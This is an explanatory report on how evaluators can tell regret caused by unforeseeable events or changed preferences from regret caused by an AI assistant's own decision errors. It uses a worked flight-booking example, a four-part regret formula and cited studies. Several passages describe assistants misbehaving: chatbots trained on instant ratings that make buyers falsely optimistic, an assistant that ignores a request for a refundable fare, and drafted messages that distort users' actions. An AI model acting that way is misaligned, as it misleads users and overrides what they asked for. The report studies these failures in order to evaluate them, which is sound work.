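# Telling regret caused by new information from regret caused by a flawed AI action

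## Why a user's regret does not show that the AI erred

AI assistants now act for people, for example by buying tickets, sending messages and changing settings, and people later regret some of these actions. Regret here means a person's later judgement or feeling that another action would have been better. Companies that build assistants and researchers who study them have good reason to collect these regrets, because someone who regrets an action has usually seen some of its consequences. But people may regret an action because facts came out that nobody could have known when the assistant acted, because they now want something different, or because the assistant made a mistake it could have avoided. Only the last is a fault in the assistant, and people often report their regret in the same words whatever caused it.

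Suppose a user asks an assistant on Monday to arrange a trip for the following week, and the assistant buys a non-refundable plane ticket. On Friday the user writes, "I wish you hadn't booked that."

Suppose that on Wednesday the airline's cabin crew announced a strike for the day of travel. The user would now rather take the train but can't get the fare back. No information available on Monday pointed to a strike, and a cheap fixed ticket was a reasonable purchase for someone who meant to travel. This is new-information regret, which arises only because of facts that no one could have known when the assistant acted.

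In another version of this case, the crew gave notice the week before, and by Monday the notice was on the airline's site, on a page the assistant never opened. The user loses the same money and sends the same message on Friday. But an assistant that had checked the site before spending money it could not recover would probably have bought something else.

In another version there is no strike, and the user no longer wants to take the trip, which is changed-preference regret. In yet another, the user asked on Monday for a refundable fare, but the assistant bought the non-refundable one because it was cheaper, and the user finds this out from the receipt on Friday.

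An assistant can also make a mistake that the user doesn't regret. In another version of the example, the user asked for a refundable fare, but the assistant ignored the request and booked a nonrefundable one. The trip went ahead as planned, and the user is pleased to have saved eighty euros. The assistant made the same mistake as in the version with the receipt.

Decision time is the moment the AI commits to an action, in this case the payment on Monday. A long task has several decision times. If the assistant had also booked an airport transfer on Thursday, a day after the strike announcement, the transfer could be a mistake even though the flight was not.

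The information state is everything the AI had or could reasonably have obtained when it made the decision. It includes the user's messages, the fare rules and the strike notice on the airline's site, even if the AI didn't open that page. The word "reasonably" matters because no AI can read everything before it buys a ticket.

Luck is the part of a result, good or bad, that the information available when the AI acted did not determine. Suppose the AI acted on Monday and a crew first announced a strike on Wednesday. The strike is bad luck. It would be mostly not luck if the notice had already been up on Monday, though some luck would remain because crews do call strikes off.

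### Why evaluators wait for regret

The alternative to waiting is to ask the user straight away, and much of the training of chat assistants has worked like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare an assistant's answers, and training pushes the assistant towards the kind of answer they rated higher. A rating at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast, because the user has not yet taken the flight or unpacked the television, and that forecast depends on what the assistant has just told them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an assistant trained on such ratings is therefore rewarded for making people optimistic.

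The researchers tested this with 200 online participants in a simulated shop. Each participant had a requirement to meet, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask a chatbot about the products before deciding whether to buy. The two chatbots were versions of the open model Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome. Participants rated the service after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the regret rate was calculated from these choices.

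The two chatbots looked about equally good on the first ratings alone. The one trained on immediate ratings scored 3.74 out of 5, and the other scored 3.69. After the outcome, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65 and had a regret rate of 0.64, while the other scored 3.71 and had a regret rate of 0.23.

That is strong evidence that instant approval can miss a harm, but weaker evidence that regret picks out errors in general, because little else in the shop could cause regret. The chatbot could see the product table and the buyer could not. The experimenters fixed each buyer's requirement, so nobody changed their mind about what they wanted, and no outside event like a strike could happen between the purchase and the second rating. Apart from some features that the table left unspecified, buyers later learned only what the chatbot already knew. Under those conditions, regret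 is a good sign of bad advice. When an assistant books flights, regret can also come from a change of mind or an event after the booking.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion about instant approval. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that were not really their own. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, exchanges with moderate or severe potential for this received more thumbs-up than the baseline.

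Some users who sent messages drafted by Claude later expressed regret, with phrases like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues take expressions of regret to indicate that a misaligned action or value judgement has occurred, meaning one at odds with the person's own values. This seems fair for "it wasn't me", since the complaint is about the message itself and would stand even if the message had been well received. Another of their examples, "I can't believe I listened to what you said", is less clear, because a person could write that after sound advice and bad luck.

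Researchers found signs of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations. They consider their estimates probably a lower bound, because many people who regret acting on an assistant's guidance never return to say so. Missing these users does lower the count, but the count could also be inflated if some of the regrets in it came from bad luck alone.

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues argued for waiting before asking users for their judgement in *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), which predates today's chat assistants and concerns recommender systems, the software that picks what people see on feeds and video sites. Many people say they watch more television than they endorse afterwards, and several arguments suggest that informed, retrospective judgements are better than immediate ones. Stray and colleagues suggest showing users a summary of their past month and asking, after some reflection,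 how well it matches their goals. Versions of this idea have circulated in the technology industry as "the regret test".

For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2025), Guo, Fu and colleagues captured the phone screens of 17 Android users every five seconds for a week, and each evening the participants marked the sessions they regretted. On social media, they most regretted viewing algorithmically recommended content and comments. The researchers deliberately did not define regret, so a participant could mean that the session had turned out badly, that opening the app had been a poor choice, or both. This ambiguity does little harm when the question is which features of an app leave people unhappy, but it matters much more when the question is whether a particular action was a mistake.

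### Regretting the result and regretting the decision

Psychologists have names for the two meanings that Guo and colleagues left open. Connolly and Zeelenberg (2002), in *Regret in Decision Making*, proposed decision justification theory, which holds that regret about a decision has two core components: one that comes from comparing the outcome with some alternative, and self-blame for having chosen poorly. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, call these outcome regret and process regret. They borrow an example from the economist Robert Sugden, in which someone leaves a party slightly drunk, drives home, arrives safely and regrets it the next morning. Since there was no bad outcome, what the driver regrets is the decision to drive.

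People can feel process regret before there is any result to react to. Inbar and colleagues (2011) point to a study by Pieters and Zeelenberg, who measured voters' regret after an election but before the new government took power. In that line of work, people who acted against their earlier intentions felt more regret regardless of the outcome. Having a good reason for a decision can reduce regret. In four studies reported in *Regret in repeat purchase versus switching decisions* (Inman and Zeelenberg, 2002), consumers with a good reason to switch felt less regret after a bad switch than after a bad repeat purchase.

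In the flight case, the strike announced on Wednesday justifies only outcome regret. The ignored request for a refundable fare justifies process regret, even if the trip goes well. An evaluator cannot simply ask users which kind they feel, because people mix the two. Wright's *The Influence of Regret on Choice* (2004) reports five questionnaire studies in which a more severe outcome could increase regret about the decision as well as regret about the outcome. This resembles outcome bias, the habit of rating the same decision better or worse according to how it turned out. The studies also gave the theory some support, since people who thought a choice justifiable tended to regret the decision less. Still, a user who has lost a thousand euros on a flight will probably think worse of the booking than one who has lost fifty, even if the facts are otherwise identical.

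Self-blame can also grow when nothing about the decision has changed. *The impact of doubt on the experience of regret*, by van de Calseyde, Zeelenberg and Evers, reports six sets of studies with 2,268 participants. Doubts that arose after a decision made regret stronger because people blamed themselves more for choosing badly. So even a sincere report of process regret does not show that the process was bad.

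The purpose of regret may partly explain this. Dix and Kefalidou, in *Regret from cognition to code*, describe regret as a learning mechanism that draws attention to moments where a small change in behaviour would have made a large difference. A simplified computer model built on this idea needed between a third and a tenth of the usual number of training examples. On their account, however, people feel regret even about things they couldn't have known, and reminding themselves of that usually fails to soften the emotion. If they are right, a user who nearly chose the train on Monday will feel the strike more sharply than one who never considered it, though the assistant had the same information in both cases.

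The other side of the comparison is often imaginary, too. On Friday the user compares a lost fare with a train journey that never took place and so had no chance to run late. Zeelenberg and Pieters cite work in which choosing alone made the rejected option more attractive. According to research by Daniel Feiler and Johannes Müller-Trede, reported by Sanchez (2022) in *New psychology research uncovers a "hidden source" of regret*, regret may be weaker when people can see how the rejected option would have turned out.

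Most of this research concerns choices people made themselves, but here an assistant did the choosing. Researchers once disagreed about whether that matters. In *Regret and Responsibility in the Evaluation of Decision Outcomes*, Connolly, Ordóñez and Coughlan challenged the view that feelings about bad outcomes involve self-blame by comparing hypothetical people who had the same gains or losses, some through their own choice and some without having chosen. In *Reconsidering the Relation between Regret and Responsibility*, Zeelenberg, van Dijk and Manstead (1998) responded by asking about regret and disappointment separately. They found more regret when people had made the choice themselves and more disappointment when a computer had made the assignment.

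A user whose assistant blundered may be disappointed or angry about the blunder but, in the strict sense, regret only their own decision to hand over the booking. This report's broad definition of regret covers all of these reactions, but a survey question worded "do you regret this?" may not capture them all. The reactions also predict different behaviour. Zeelenberg and Pieters found that, among customers unhappy with a service, regret predicted switching to another provider while disappointment predicted complaining, so a company that only counts complaints will miss some of its regretful customers.

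### Sound and unsound decisions, good and bad results

Whether a decision was sound depends on the information available when it was made, but its result also depends on luck. The flight case includes examples of sound and unsound decisions, each with good and bad results.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | The user has firm plans, the assistant buys the cheap fixed fare, and the trip goes ahead | The assistant makes the same purchase, and the crew announces a strike on Wednesday |
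| Unsound decision | The assistant ignores the request for a refundable fare, and the trip goes ahead for less money | The assistant misses the strike notice already on the airline's site, and the user loses the fare |

An evaluator wants to know whether the AI's decision to book was sound, but reports of regret mostly reflect how the booking turned out. The user who lost interest in the trip is hard to classify by outcome, because the ticket is still exactly what they asked for. The decision was sound, provided that nothing the user said on Monday suggested they were wavering.

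Using regret as a label for error would damage training. An assistant punished for every regretted booking would, after enough strikes like Wednesday's, learn to stop booking fixed fares, and users with firm plans would pay extra for flexibility they don't need. The pleased user's rating would also reward the assistant for ignoring a request for a refundable fare, and the next person who makes that request may need the refund.

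If strikes and other bad luck affect two assistants equally over thousands of bookings, the one with more regrets is probably worse. Liang and colleagues could compare two chatbots by their regret rates because they assigned participants at random and gave both groups the same scenarios. Outside an experiment, this comparison is less reliable, because a single strike can spoil every booking on one airline in the same week, and people who often change their plans may favour one assistant. An assistant's regret rate also can't show whether it made a mistake on Monday. A regret can be divided, even numerically, into the parts due to each cause, but only with information about Monday that Friday's message does not contain.

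Averaging does not help with the lucky booking. The user saved eighty euros and has no complaint, so an evaluator who reviews bookings only when users regret them will never look at it.

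## Splitting one regret into its parts

An evaluator with enough information about Monday can divide Friday's regret into four amounts that add up exactly to the total. The evaluator does this by comparing the ticket the assistant bought with the one it should have bought given Monday's information, and with the one that turned out best.

### The four parts

Write w for how events turned out, for example that the crew went on strike. V(x, w) is what an action x is worth to the user if events turn out as w, judged by what the user wanted at decision time. N(x, w) is the worth of the same action judged by what the user wants now. Three actions matter:

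- C, the action the AI chose
- B, the best action on the information state, meaning the one with the highest expected V
- H, the best action in hindsight, meaning the one with the highest V given what actually happened

Expected V is an average over everything that might have happened, with each possibility weighted by how likely the information state made it.

Regret, as a number, is the value lost against the best alternative, and people judge that loss by the preferences they have now:

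R = max N(x, w) − N(C, w)

The maximum runs over every action the AI could have taken. If the user's preferences had stayed the same, the regret would have been V(H, w) − V(C, w). P is what the change of preferences adds to that:

P = R − [V(H, w) − V(C, w)]

Adding and subtracting the value of B splits the rest:

V(H, w) − V(C, w) = [V(H, w) − V(B, w)] + [V(B, w) − V(C, w)]

G is the gap between the best action in hindsight and the best action on the information state:

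G = V(H, w) − V(B, w)

The remaining amount, V(B, w) − V(C, w), is how much better off the user would have been if the AI had chosen B. Its expected value on the information state is D, the decision error:

D = E[V(B, w) − V(C, w)]

The actual amount usually differs from the expected one. L, for luck, is the difference:

L = [V(B, w) − V(C, w)] − D

Adding everything up gives the identity:

R = D + L + G + P

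D is never negative because B has the highest expected value by definition, and G is never negative because H has the highest actual value. L and P can each be positive or negative. The mean of L given the information state is zero because L measures how far an amount is from its own mean.

If the AI chose B, then D and L are both zero. The whole loss from an unforeseeable strike then appears in G, even though people would ordinarily call the strike bad luck. L covers only the luck that made the loss from a mistake larger or smaller than expected.

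### The flight case in numbers

Suppose the trip is worth 1,000 euros to the user. A non-refundable fare is 400 euros, and a fully refundable fare is 500. Let p be the chance, given Monday's information, that the trip cannot go ahead.

| | Trip goes ahead | Trip cannot go ahead | Expected value | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable | 600 | −400 | 600 − 1,000p | 500 | 200 |
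| Refundable | 500 | 0 | 500 − 500p | 450 | 300 |

The expected values are equal at p = 0.2. Below that the assistant should buy the cheap fare, and above it the refundable one.

At p = 0.1, the cheap fare is better by 50 on average. If the trip is cancelled, the user loses 400 but would have lost nothing with a refundable ticket, so the regret is 400. All of it is G, because the assistant bought the right ticket.

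At p = 0.4, the cheap fare is the wrong choice because its expected cost is 100 higher than the refundable fare's. A cancellation costs the user the same 400, and the user may well send the same message. But the refundable fare is now both what the assistant should have bought and what turned out best, so G is zero. The 400 consists of a decision error of 100 and bad luck of 300.

If the trip goes ahead at p = 0.4, the user has no regret, because the cheap ticket was the best one to hold. D is still 100, and G, which is what the refundable fare would have cost the user in hindsight, is also 100. Good luck of 200 offsets both.

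Finally, suppose that p is 0.1 and nothing stops the trip, but the user stops wanting it. The trip is now worth nothing to them, and they have spent 400 on the ticket. There is nothing to regret by the preferences they had on Monday, so all 400 of the regret is P.

| The assistant bought the non-refundable fare and | D | L | G | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at p = 0.1 the trip fell through | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
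| at p = 0.4 the trip fell through | 100 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| at p = 0.4 the trip went ahead | 100 | −200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| at p = 0.1 the user stopped wanting the trip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

P can also be negative. If the assistant had bought the refundable fare for this last user, the regret under Monday's preferences would be 100 because of the extra cost. But the user would now take the refund and regret nothing, so P would be −100.

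### The value of perfect information

The average of G has a name of its own. Taking expectations on the information state gives

E[G] = E[max V(x, w)] − max E[V(x, w)]

The first term is the value the user could expect if the assistant learned w before choosing, and the second is the value the user can expect from the best choice made without knowing w. The difference is the expected value of perfect information, which is the most that someone who cares only about expected value would give up to learn w in advance.

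At p = 0.1, G is 400 in one case out of ten and otherwise zero, so perfect information is worth 40. Its value is 60 at p = 0.4 and peaks at 80 when p = 0.2. Close calls therefore produce the most regret on average, even without a mistake.

Health economists use this quantity to decide which research to pay for. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a government adopts a pollution policy only if it expects the policy to prevent more than 500 strokes a year. The model predicts about 375, so the government does not adopt the policy. If the true figure is 450, learning it would not change the decision, so the information has no value. If the true figure is 600, the government has missed 100 strokes' worth of benefit, which is G for this case. Averaging G over the possible true figures gives the expected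 value of perfect information.

Some authors call this average "regret". Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Covariance*, defines regret as what a decision-maker loses on average by committing to one decision before learning the true costs, and credits the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961). A decision-maker can have high regret in this sense without having done anything wrong.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of how well language-model agents get information out of people, measures the value of each hidden fact by the regret of not knowing it. That regret is zero when the same plan is best whatever the fact turns out to be, and it depends on what else the agent knows. For example, a coming strike doesn't affect the choice of fare if the assistant already knows that the user's employer will reimburse any lost ticket.

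Since L averages to zero, expected regret with stable preferences is D plus the expected value of perfect information. At p = 0.4 that is 100 + 60 = 160, which matches a regret of 400 in 40% of cases. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, applied the same split to a language model moving through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activations and its values from its choices. In positions held out from fitting the belief estimates, expected regret barely fell when the model reasoned before acting, from 0.700 to 0.670. The part due to acting against its own beliefs fell more, from 0.316 to 0.199, but a rise in the value of perfect information from 0.384 to 0.472 offset most of that improvement in the total.

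Okcu and colleagues measured the loss against the model's estimated beliefs, even though the model could see the whole grid. Nothing about the grid was uncertain given the information state as defined here, so perfect information would have been worth nothing, and any loss from a bad move would have been D. The estimates were also rough. After the model had reasoned, the researchers could read its exact position correctly only 13.1% of the time.

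### Charging the AI 100 or 400

After a cancellation at p = 0.4, how much of the 400 should an evaluator charge to the assistant? There are two defensible answers.

An evaluator scoring the decision gives it a penalty of 100, because on Monday the cheap fare was worth 100 less than the refundable one. This is true whether or not the crew later strikes.

An evaluator who wants to know how much of the loss the mistake caused attributes 400, which is D + L, to it, because the airline would have returned the money if the assistant had bought the refundable fare, as it should have. At p = 0.1, the evaluator attributes none of the loss to a mistake, because a faultless assistant would have bought the same ticket and the user would have lost the same 400.

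Chockler and Halpern (2004) make a similar distinction in *Responsibility and Blame*. Their degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known, while their degree of blame depends on what the agent knew, or perhaps should have known. In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. Charging 400 resembles judging responsibility, and charging 100 resembles judging blame. The match is loose because D depends on what else the agent could have done, which Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out.

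Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, base blame on how much more likely the agent's action made a bad outcome than some other action would have, using the probabilities from before the agent acted. They then reduce the blame if the alternative was costlier. For the lost fare, the blame before this reduction is 0.4 at p = 0.4, but it is also 0.1 at p = 0.1, where buying the cheap fare was right. The definition covers one bad outcome at a time, whereas D also counts the 100 that the cheap fare saves whenever the trip goes ahead.

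Over many bookings, the charges of 100 and 400 average out to the same amount, provided that the evaluator also credits the assistant when a mistake turns out well. At p = 0.4, the mistake costs the user 400 in 40% of cases and saves 100 in the other 60%, so the average cost is 100. A company that compensates the users who lose money but doesn't collect the savings from the others will pay an average of 160 per booking. D is the better figure for comparing or training assistants, because two assistants that make the same choice on the same information get the same score. The 400 figure seems right for deciding what a particular user is owed.

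### Probabilities, preferences and options

The calculation assumes that evaluators agree on the probabilities, can measure old and new preferences on one scale, and know which actions were available. Any of these assumptions may fail outside a worked example.

Disagreement about probabilities often has little effect on the size of the decision error, D. When p is above 0.2, buying the cheap fare has a decision error of 500p − 100 euros. A reviewer who puts p at 0.15 finds no error, while one who puts it at 0.25 finds an error of 25 euros. This dispute makes little difference if an evaluator reports D as an amount, but it can reverse the verdict if the evaluator reports only "right" or "wrong". The disagreement is more serious between reviewers who put p at 0.1 and 0.4, because their estimates of D differ by 100 euros.

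The relevant p is the one the information state supports, which may differ from the one the AI believed. How much the AI should have looked up is a separate question, but suppose it could have opened the strike notice, which put p at 0.4. An assistant that never opened the notice might have believed p was 0.1 and acted sensibly on that belief. The gap between belief and action, as Okcu and colleagues measure it, would be zero, but D would be 100.

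An evaluator also can't work out what the AI believed from what it bought. An assistant that buys the cheap fare may think a strike unlikely, or it may think a strike fairly likely but expect the user's employer to cover 300 of a lost fare, which would make the cheap fare right even at p = 0.4. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) found in simulations that choices under uncertainty showed how closely an agent followed expected utility, but gave only weak information about its beliefs and values separately, because a difference in one could offset a difference in the other.

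The common scale is the hardest assumption to defend. P is the difference between a regret measured by new preferences and one measured by old preferences, so both must be in the same units. In the flight case, both can be measured in money, since the user loses 400 euros either way. Jackson and colleagues make a similar assumption, that a decision-maker will convert every outcome into a single measure. They cite NICE, which decides what the British health service should fund and pays around £20,000 to £30,000 for a quality-adjusted year of life, but that is one decision-maker's exchange rate at one time.

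Suppose the user takes the trip and later comes to believe that flying is wrong. The fare doesn't show how much they regret the trip. If an evaluator doubles the scale for the new preferences, R doubles and P grows too, but D, L and G don't change because they use only the old preferences. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether the AI erred therefore doesn't need a common scale for the old and new preferences.

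P also depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose p is 0.1, the user loses interest on Tuesday and the crew announces the strike on Wednesday. Either event alone would have caused a regret of 400. Under the identity, the whole 400 goes in G and none in P, because the user would have regretted the ticket anyway under Monday's preferences. An evaluator who counted the change of mind first would put the 400 in P instead. D is zero in either order. The evaluator needs separate evidence to establish that the user's preferences really changed.

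The list of options affects everything except P in this example. Suppose the user could also have taken a train for 650, which would have got them there whatever the crew did and so was worth 350. At p = 0.1 the cheap flight is still the right purchase, but a cancellation now causes a regret of 750, because the user has lost 400 and could have gained 350. At p = 0.4 the train beats the refundable flight by 50, so the decision error rises from 100 to 150. Adding an option can never make D smaller, so an evaluator who keeps adding alternatives that nobody would have found on Monday will eventually find a mistake in nearly every booking.

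Researchers can meet all these assumptions by building the test themselves. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) scores language models on 324 three-stage scenarios about relying on imperfect partners. The score at each stage is how much more the model's action is expected to cost than the best one, given the history so far and assuming the best possible choices afterwards. This is D for a task with several decisions, and a mistake at the last stage doesn't count against a sound choice at the beginning. The benchmark then divides each score by the gap between the best and worst available actions. If buying no ticket is the worst option in the flight case, the error at p = 0.4 becomes 100 out of 300, or a third. This puts mistakes about a flight and a kettle on the same scale, but the scaled scores no longer show which mistake cost more.

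### What machine learning means by regret

In machine learning, regret is usually measured over a series of decisions. Researchers compare a learner's total result with that of the best fixed policy, the single rule that would have done best if followed throughout. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) uses this measure for language models that predict with the help of several experts. A model's regret over 100 rounds is its number of errors minus that of the best single expert.

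Theorists like this measure because they can prove results about it. *ALIGN* (2026) gives a method for groups of language-model agents in which each agent's total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so over 10,000 rounds the average regret per round becomes very small.

A learner with no regret in the machine-learning sense may still leave its users with a lot of regret. Suppose an assistant makes 100 bookings, always buys the cheap fare, and ten of the trips are cancelled. Its users gain 50,000 in total, while always buying the refundable fare would have gained them 45,000. Measured against these two policies, the assistant's regret is zero whether or not the cancellations were foreseeable, but ten users regret 400 each. If nothing pointed to the cancellations, all 4,000 of the users' regret is G. If strike notices on the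 airline's site had made all ten practically certain, nearly all of it is D.

An assistant that read those notices and bought refundable fares for those ten users would gain them 54,000 and have a regret of minus 4,000. A researcher could fix the comparison by adding "check for notices first" to the list of fixed policies, and the careless assistant's regret would then be 4,000. So the measure can detect carelessness only if someone has already thought of the careful policy.

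Some versions come closer to D. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) removes luck by calculating regret from each option's true average payoff rather than from the payoffs agents happened to receive. This is possible because the experimenters set the averages. By round 100, a standard learning algorithm working alone was losing 0.25 per choice compared with an ideal player, and a version that learned from others was losing 0.11.

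In other settings, the standard used to measure regret changes as the model plays. In the auctions of *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), rival bots adapt to how a model has played, so a stronger model reduces the profit that even an ideal bidder could still make. The paper divides regret into profit from auctions that the model lost and an ideal bidder would have won, and profit that the model gave up by pricing too low in auctions it won. This division helps locate the lost profit, but it doesn't show whether the model could have known to bid differently.

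### Answer keys made from outcomes

A test built from past bookings should mark B as the correct answer for each booking. If an evaluator marks the fare that turned out best, the marked answer is H instead.

At p = 0.4, such a key marks the cheap fare as correct in 60% of cases. An assistant that always makes the mistake of booking the cheap fare therefore scores 60%, while one that always correctly books the refundable fare scores 40%. A larger file would only make these figures more precise. This happens partly because a right-or-wrong key counts overpaying by 100 and losing 400 as equal errors. An evaluator who averaged the realised values would rank the fares correctly, with about 200 for the cheap fare and 300 for the refundable one, but only after enough bookings for the luck to cancel out.

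Helzner objects to outcome keys more generally. The decision-maker can't control how an uncertainty resolves, and a key made with one set of information can penalize a choice that was sensible given another. Helzner allows that outcomes can be a fair measure under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. A key written by experts avoids the luck, but it is expensive and varies with the experts. Helzner instead proposes checking whether an agent's choices fit together as expected-utility theory requires, which needs no key. However, an assistant that always assumes there will be no strike could pass this test perfectly, so checking consistency can't replace checking the probabilities.

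Hindsight can enter even a careful analysis of individual moves. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and language models trade coloured chips. In a three-colour version, people captured 59% of the possible gains and the models 62%, but the models made far more generous offers. The researchers rightly conclude that similar results can hide different behaviour. They then classified moves by whether a better opportunity came up later. For example, they label it "forced regret" when a player accepts a trade worth $1.80 and a turn later can't take one worth $2.00. Unless the player had reason to expect the better offer, the missing 20 cents is G. Players knew that more offers were coming, so some of these early trades may have been real errors, but the label doesn't distinguish those from trades that were reasonable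 when made.

The harm grows when an AI learns from such labels. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this in 256 invented tasks. Each task had two tools, and their records showed that one was clearly more reliable. In the critical condition, an agent had used the better tool and it had failed by chance. The tasks were built so that one more failure could not make the better tool the worse choice. A language model wrote a lesson from the failed run, then a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the full records and chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note.

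Most of the effect came from tasks with no statement in their records that failures were independent. In those tasks, it was reasonable to suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken, so not every switch was a clear error. The effect was smaller but still present where the records ruled this out. When Nakayashiki told the lesson-writer to judge the decision only on the information the agent had beforehand, the rate fell to 7.5%. With a neutral instruction that let the lesson-writer conclude that nothing needed to change, it fell to 3.1%.

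## What the AI knew, could have known and should have checked

Nakayashiki's model wrote less harmful lessons when told to judge a failed run only on the information the agent had beforehand. That instruction is harder to apply to an assistant that can browse the web and question its user, because it can obtain much more information than it starts with. An evaluator can sort the information that existed on Monday into four layers.

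| Layer | Example from the flight case | Part of the information state? |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's context | The user's messages and the fare rules on the booking page | Yes |
| Within reach of its tools | A strike notice on a page the assistant never opened | If looking was worth the cost |
| Known only to the user | Whether the trip is firm | If asking was worth the cost |
| Out of reach | A strike that the crew had not yet announced | No |

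Everything in the assistant's context counts as information it had, even details it overlooked, such as a strike warning in the small print of a page it loaded.

Information counts as within reach of the tools only if the assistant had permission to access it. If the user hasn't allowed an assistant to open their private messages, an evaluator shouldn't blame it for missing what they contain, even if it was technically able to open them. The notice must also have been on the site on Monday, which is hard to confirm on Friday without a dated log.

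When only the user knows a fact, the relevant answer is the one they would have given on Monday. A user who has since lost interest in the trip might have said that day that they were certain to go, in which case asking would not have helped.

The assistant may have no way to learn a fact even though somebody knows it. On Monday, union officials may already have been planning the strike, but if they kept the plan to themselves, neither the assistant nor the user could have found out.

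### Knowledge in the model's weights

A language model also stores facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose its training data included news reports that this airline's crews often strike in July. The model answers correctly when asked about these strikes, but it didn't mention them when it booked a July flight. The fact wasn't in the context, but the assistant could have recalled it without using a tool or asking a question.

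Okcu and colleagues studied a model in a small grid, testing facts in the prompt rather than facts in the weights. In three cases that they examined closely, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. They also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to see which move it currently preferred, and asked it six questions about the grid. Its preference changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those changes all six answers stayed correct. So a model can report a fact accurately and still act against it.

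*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a similar gap. The model in the study earned less than it could have by playing the best response to its own beliefs, both when researchers extracted those beliefs from its internal activations and when the model put them into words.

An AI did not necessarily "know" everything researchers can extract from it. Okcu and colleagues could predict from a model's activations how settled it was on a move. But editing those activations to push it towards a particular move worked in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as random edits. They note that the model may still have been using the information, since other edits might have worked.

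An evaluator can test whether the assistant could have considered the July strikes by running the same version of the model again on Monday's context and asking what could go wrong with the trip. If the model mentions strikes in most runs, the assistant would have recalled them with a little more thought, and the evaluator should count that fact as available to it. If the model recalls them only when asked about strikes by name, the evaluator has supplied the hindsight. Facts that only a researcher with access to the activations could recover should not count against the assistant's decision, though they may interest its developer.

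### What a check is worth

Suppose that on Monday there is a 1/6 chance that a strike notice is on the airline's site. If there is a notice, the chance p that the trip can't go ahead is 0.4. If there isn't, p is 0.04. Before anyone looks, therefore:

p = 1/6 × 0.4 + 5/6 × 0.04 = 0.1

At p = 0.1 the cheap fare is the better purchase. An assistant that looks first will do the same thing five times out of six, because it finds no notice and buys the cheap fare. In the remaining case it finds a notice and buys the refundable fare, which is then better by 100 euros. The check therefore gains that much in one case out of six:

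value of the check = 1/6 × 100 ≈ 17

Learning for certain whether the trip would go ahead would be worth 40, as calculated in the previous section. The check is worth less because a notice makes a cancellation more likely but not certain.

Skipping the check is an error if the check is free, even though the cheap fare looks right without it, but skipping is correct if the check costs 30. That cost might be a fee, a delay during which fares rise, or the trouble of phoning the airline. Weighing the value of a check against its cost is what "reasonably" means in the definition of the information state. A fact belongs in that state if, before anyone looked, looking for it was worth more than it cost. If the check costs 30 and a notice later turns out to have been on the site, the user's regret over the lost 400 euros is new-information regret.

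An evaluator can penalize the assistant for skipping a free check in two ways. It can treat the check as a separate decision and give a penalty of 17 whenever the assistant skips it, whether or not there was a notice. Or it can wait until the page's contents are known and give a penalty of 100 for the purchase in the one case out of six where there was a notice. Both average 17 per booking, and applying both would count the same mistake twice. The flat penalty is fairer for comparing assistants, because an assistant that skips the check is equally careless whether or not the page has a notice.

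The value of a check depends on the stakes and on what the assistant already suspects. For ten travellers on the same trip, the check is worth about 167, so paying 30 for it is sensible. If the assistant recalls that crews often strike in July, and this raises the chance of a notice to 1/2, the check is worth 40. Skipping a check that would otherwise not be needed can therefore be a mistake if the assistant neglects what it remembers. But if the assistant is certain there is a notice, the check is worth nothing, because it should buy the refundable fare anyway.

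The same reasoning applies to questions, which take up the user's attention. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that an agent compare the expected gain from an answer with the effort of giving one. They criticise earlier methods for relying on confidence thresholds that need tuning for each task, or for ignoring how much is at stake. An assistant that is 60% sure the user prefers an aisle seat can book one without asking, but it may still have good reason to ask whether the trip is firm even when it is 90% sure, because a definite answer would be worth 40.

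*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that acting too early on an ambiguous request can cause irreversible mistakes. Buying a non-refundable ticket is a small example. The paper measures a question's value by how much the answer reduces uncertainty about what the user wants, and has the agent ask only if asking should also improve its use of tools. The second condition is needed because an answer can remove a lot of uncertainty without affecting the decision. For example, learning which of forty seats the user likes best doesn't help the assistant choose a fare.

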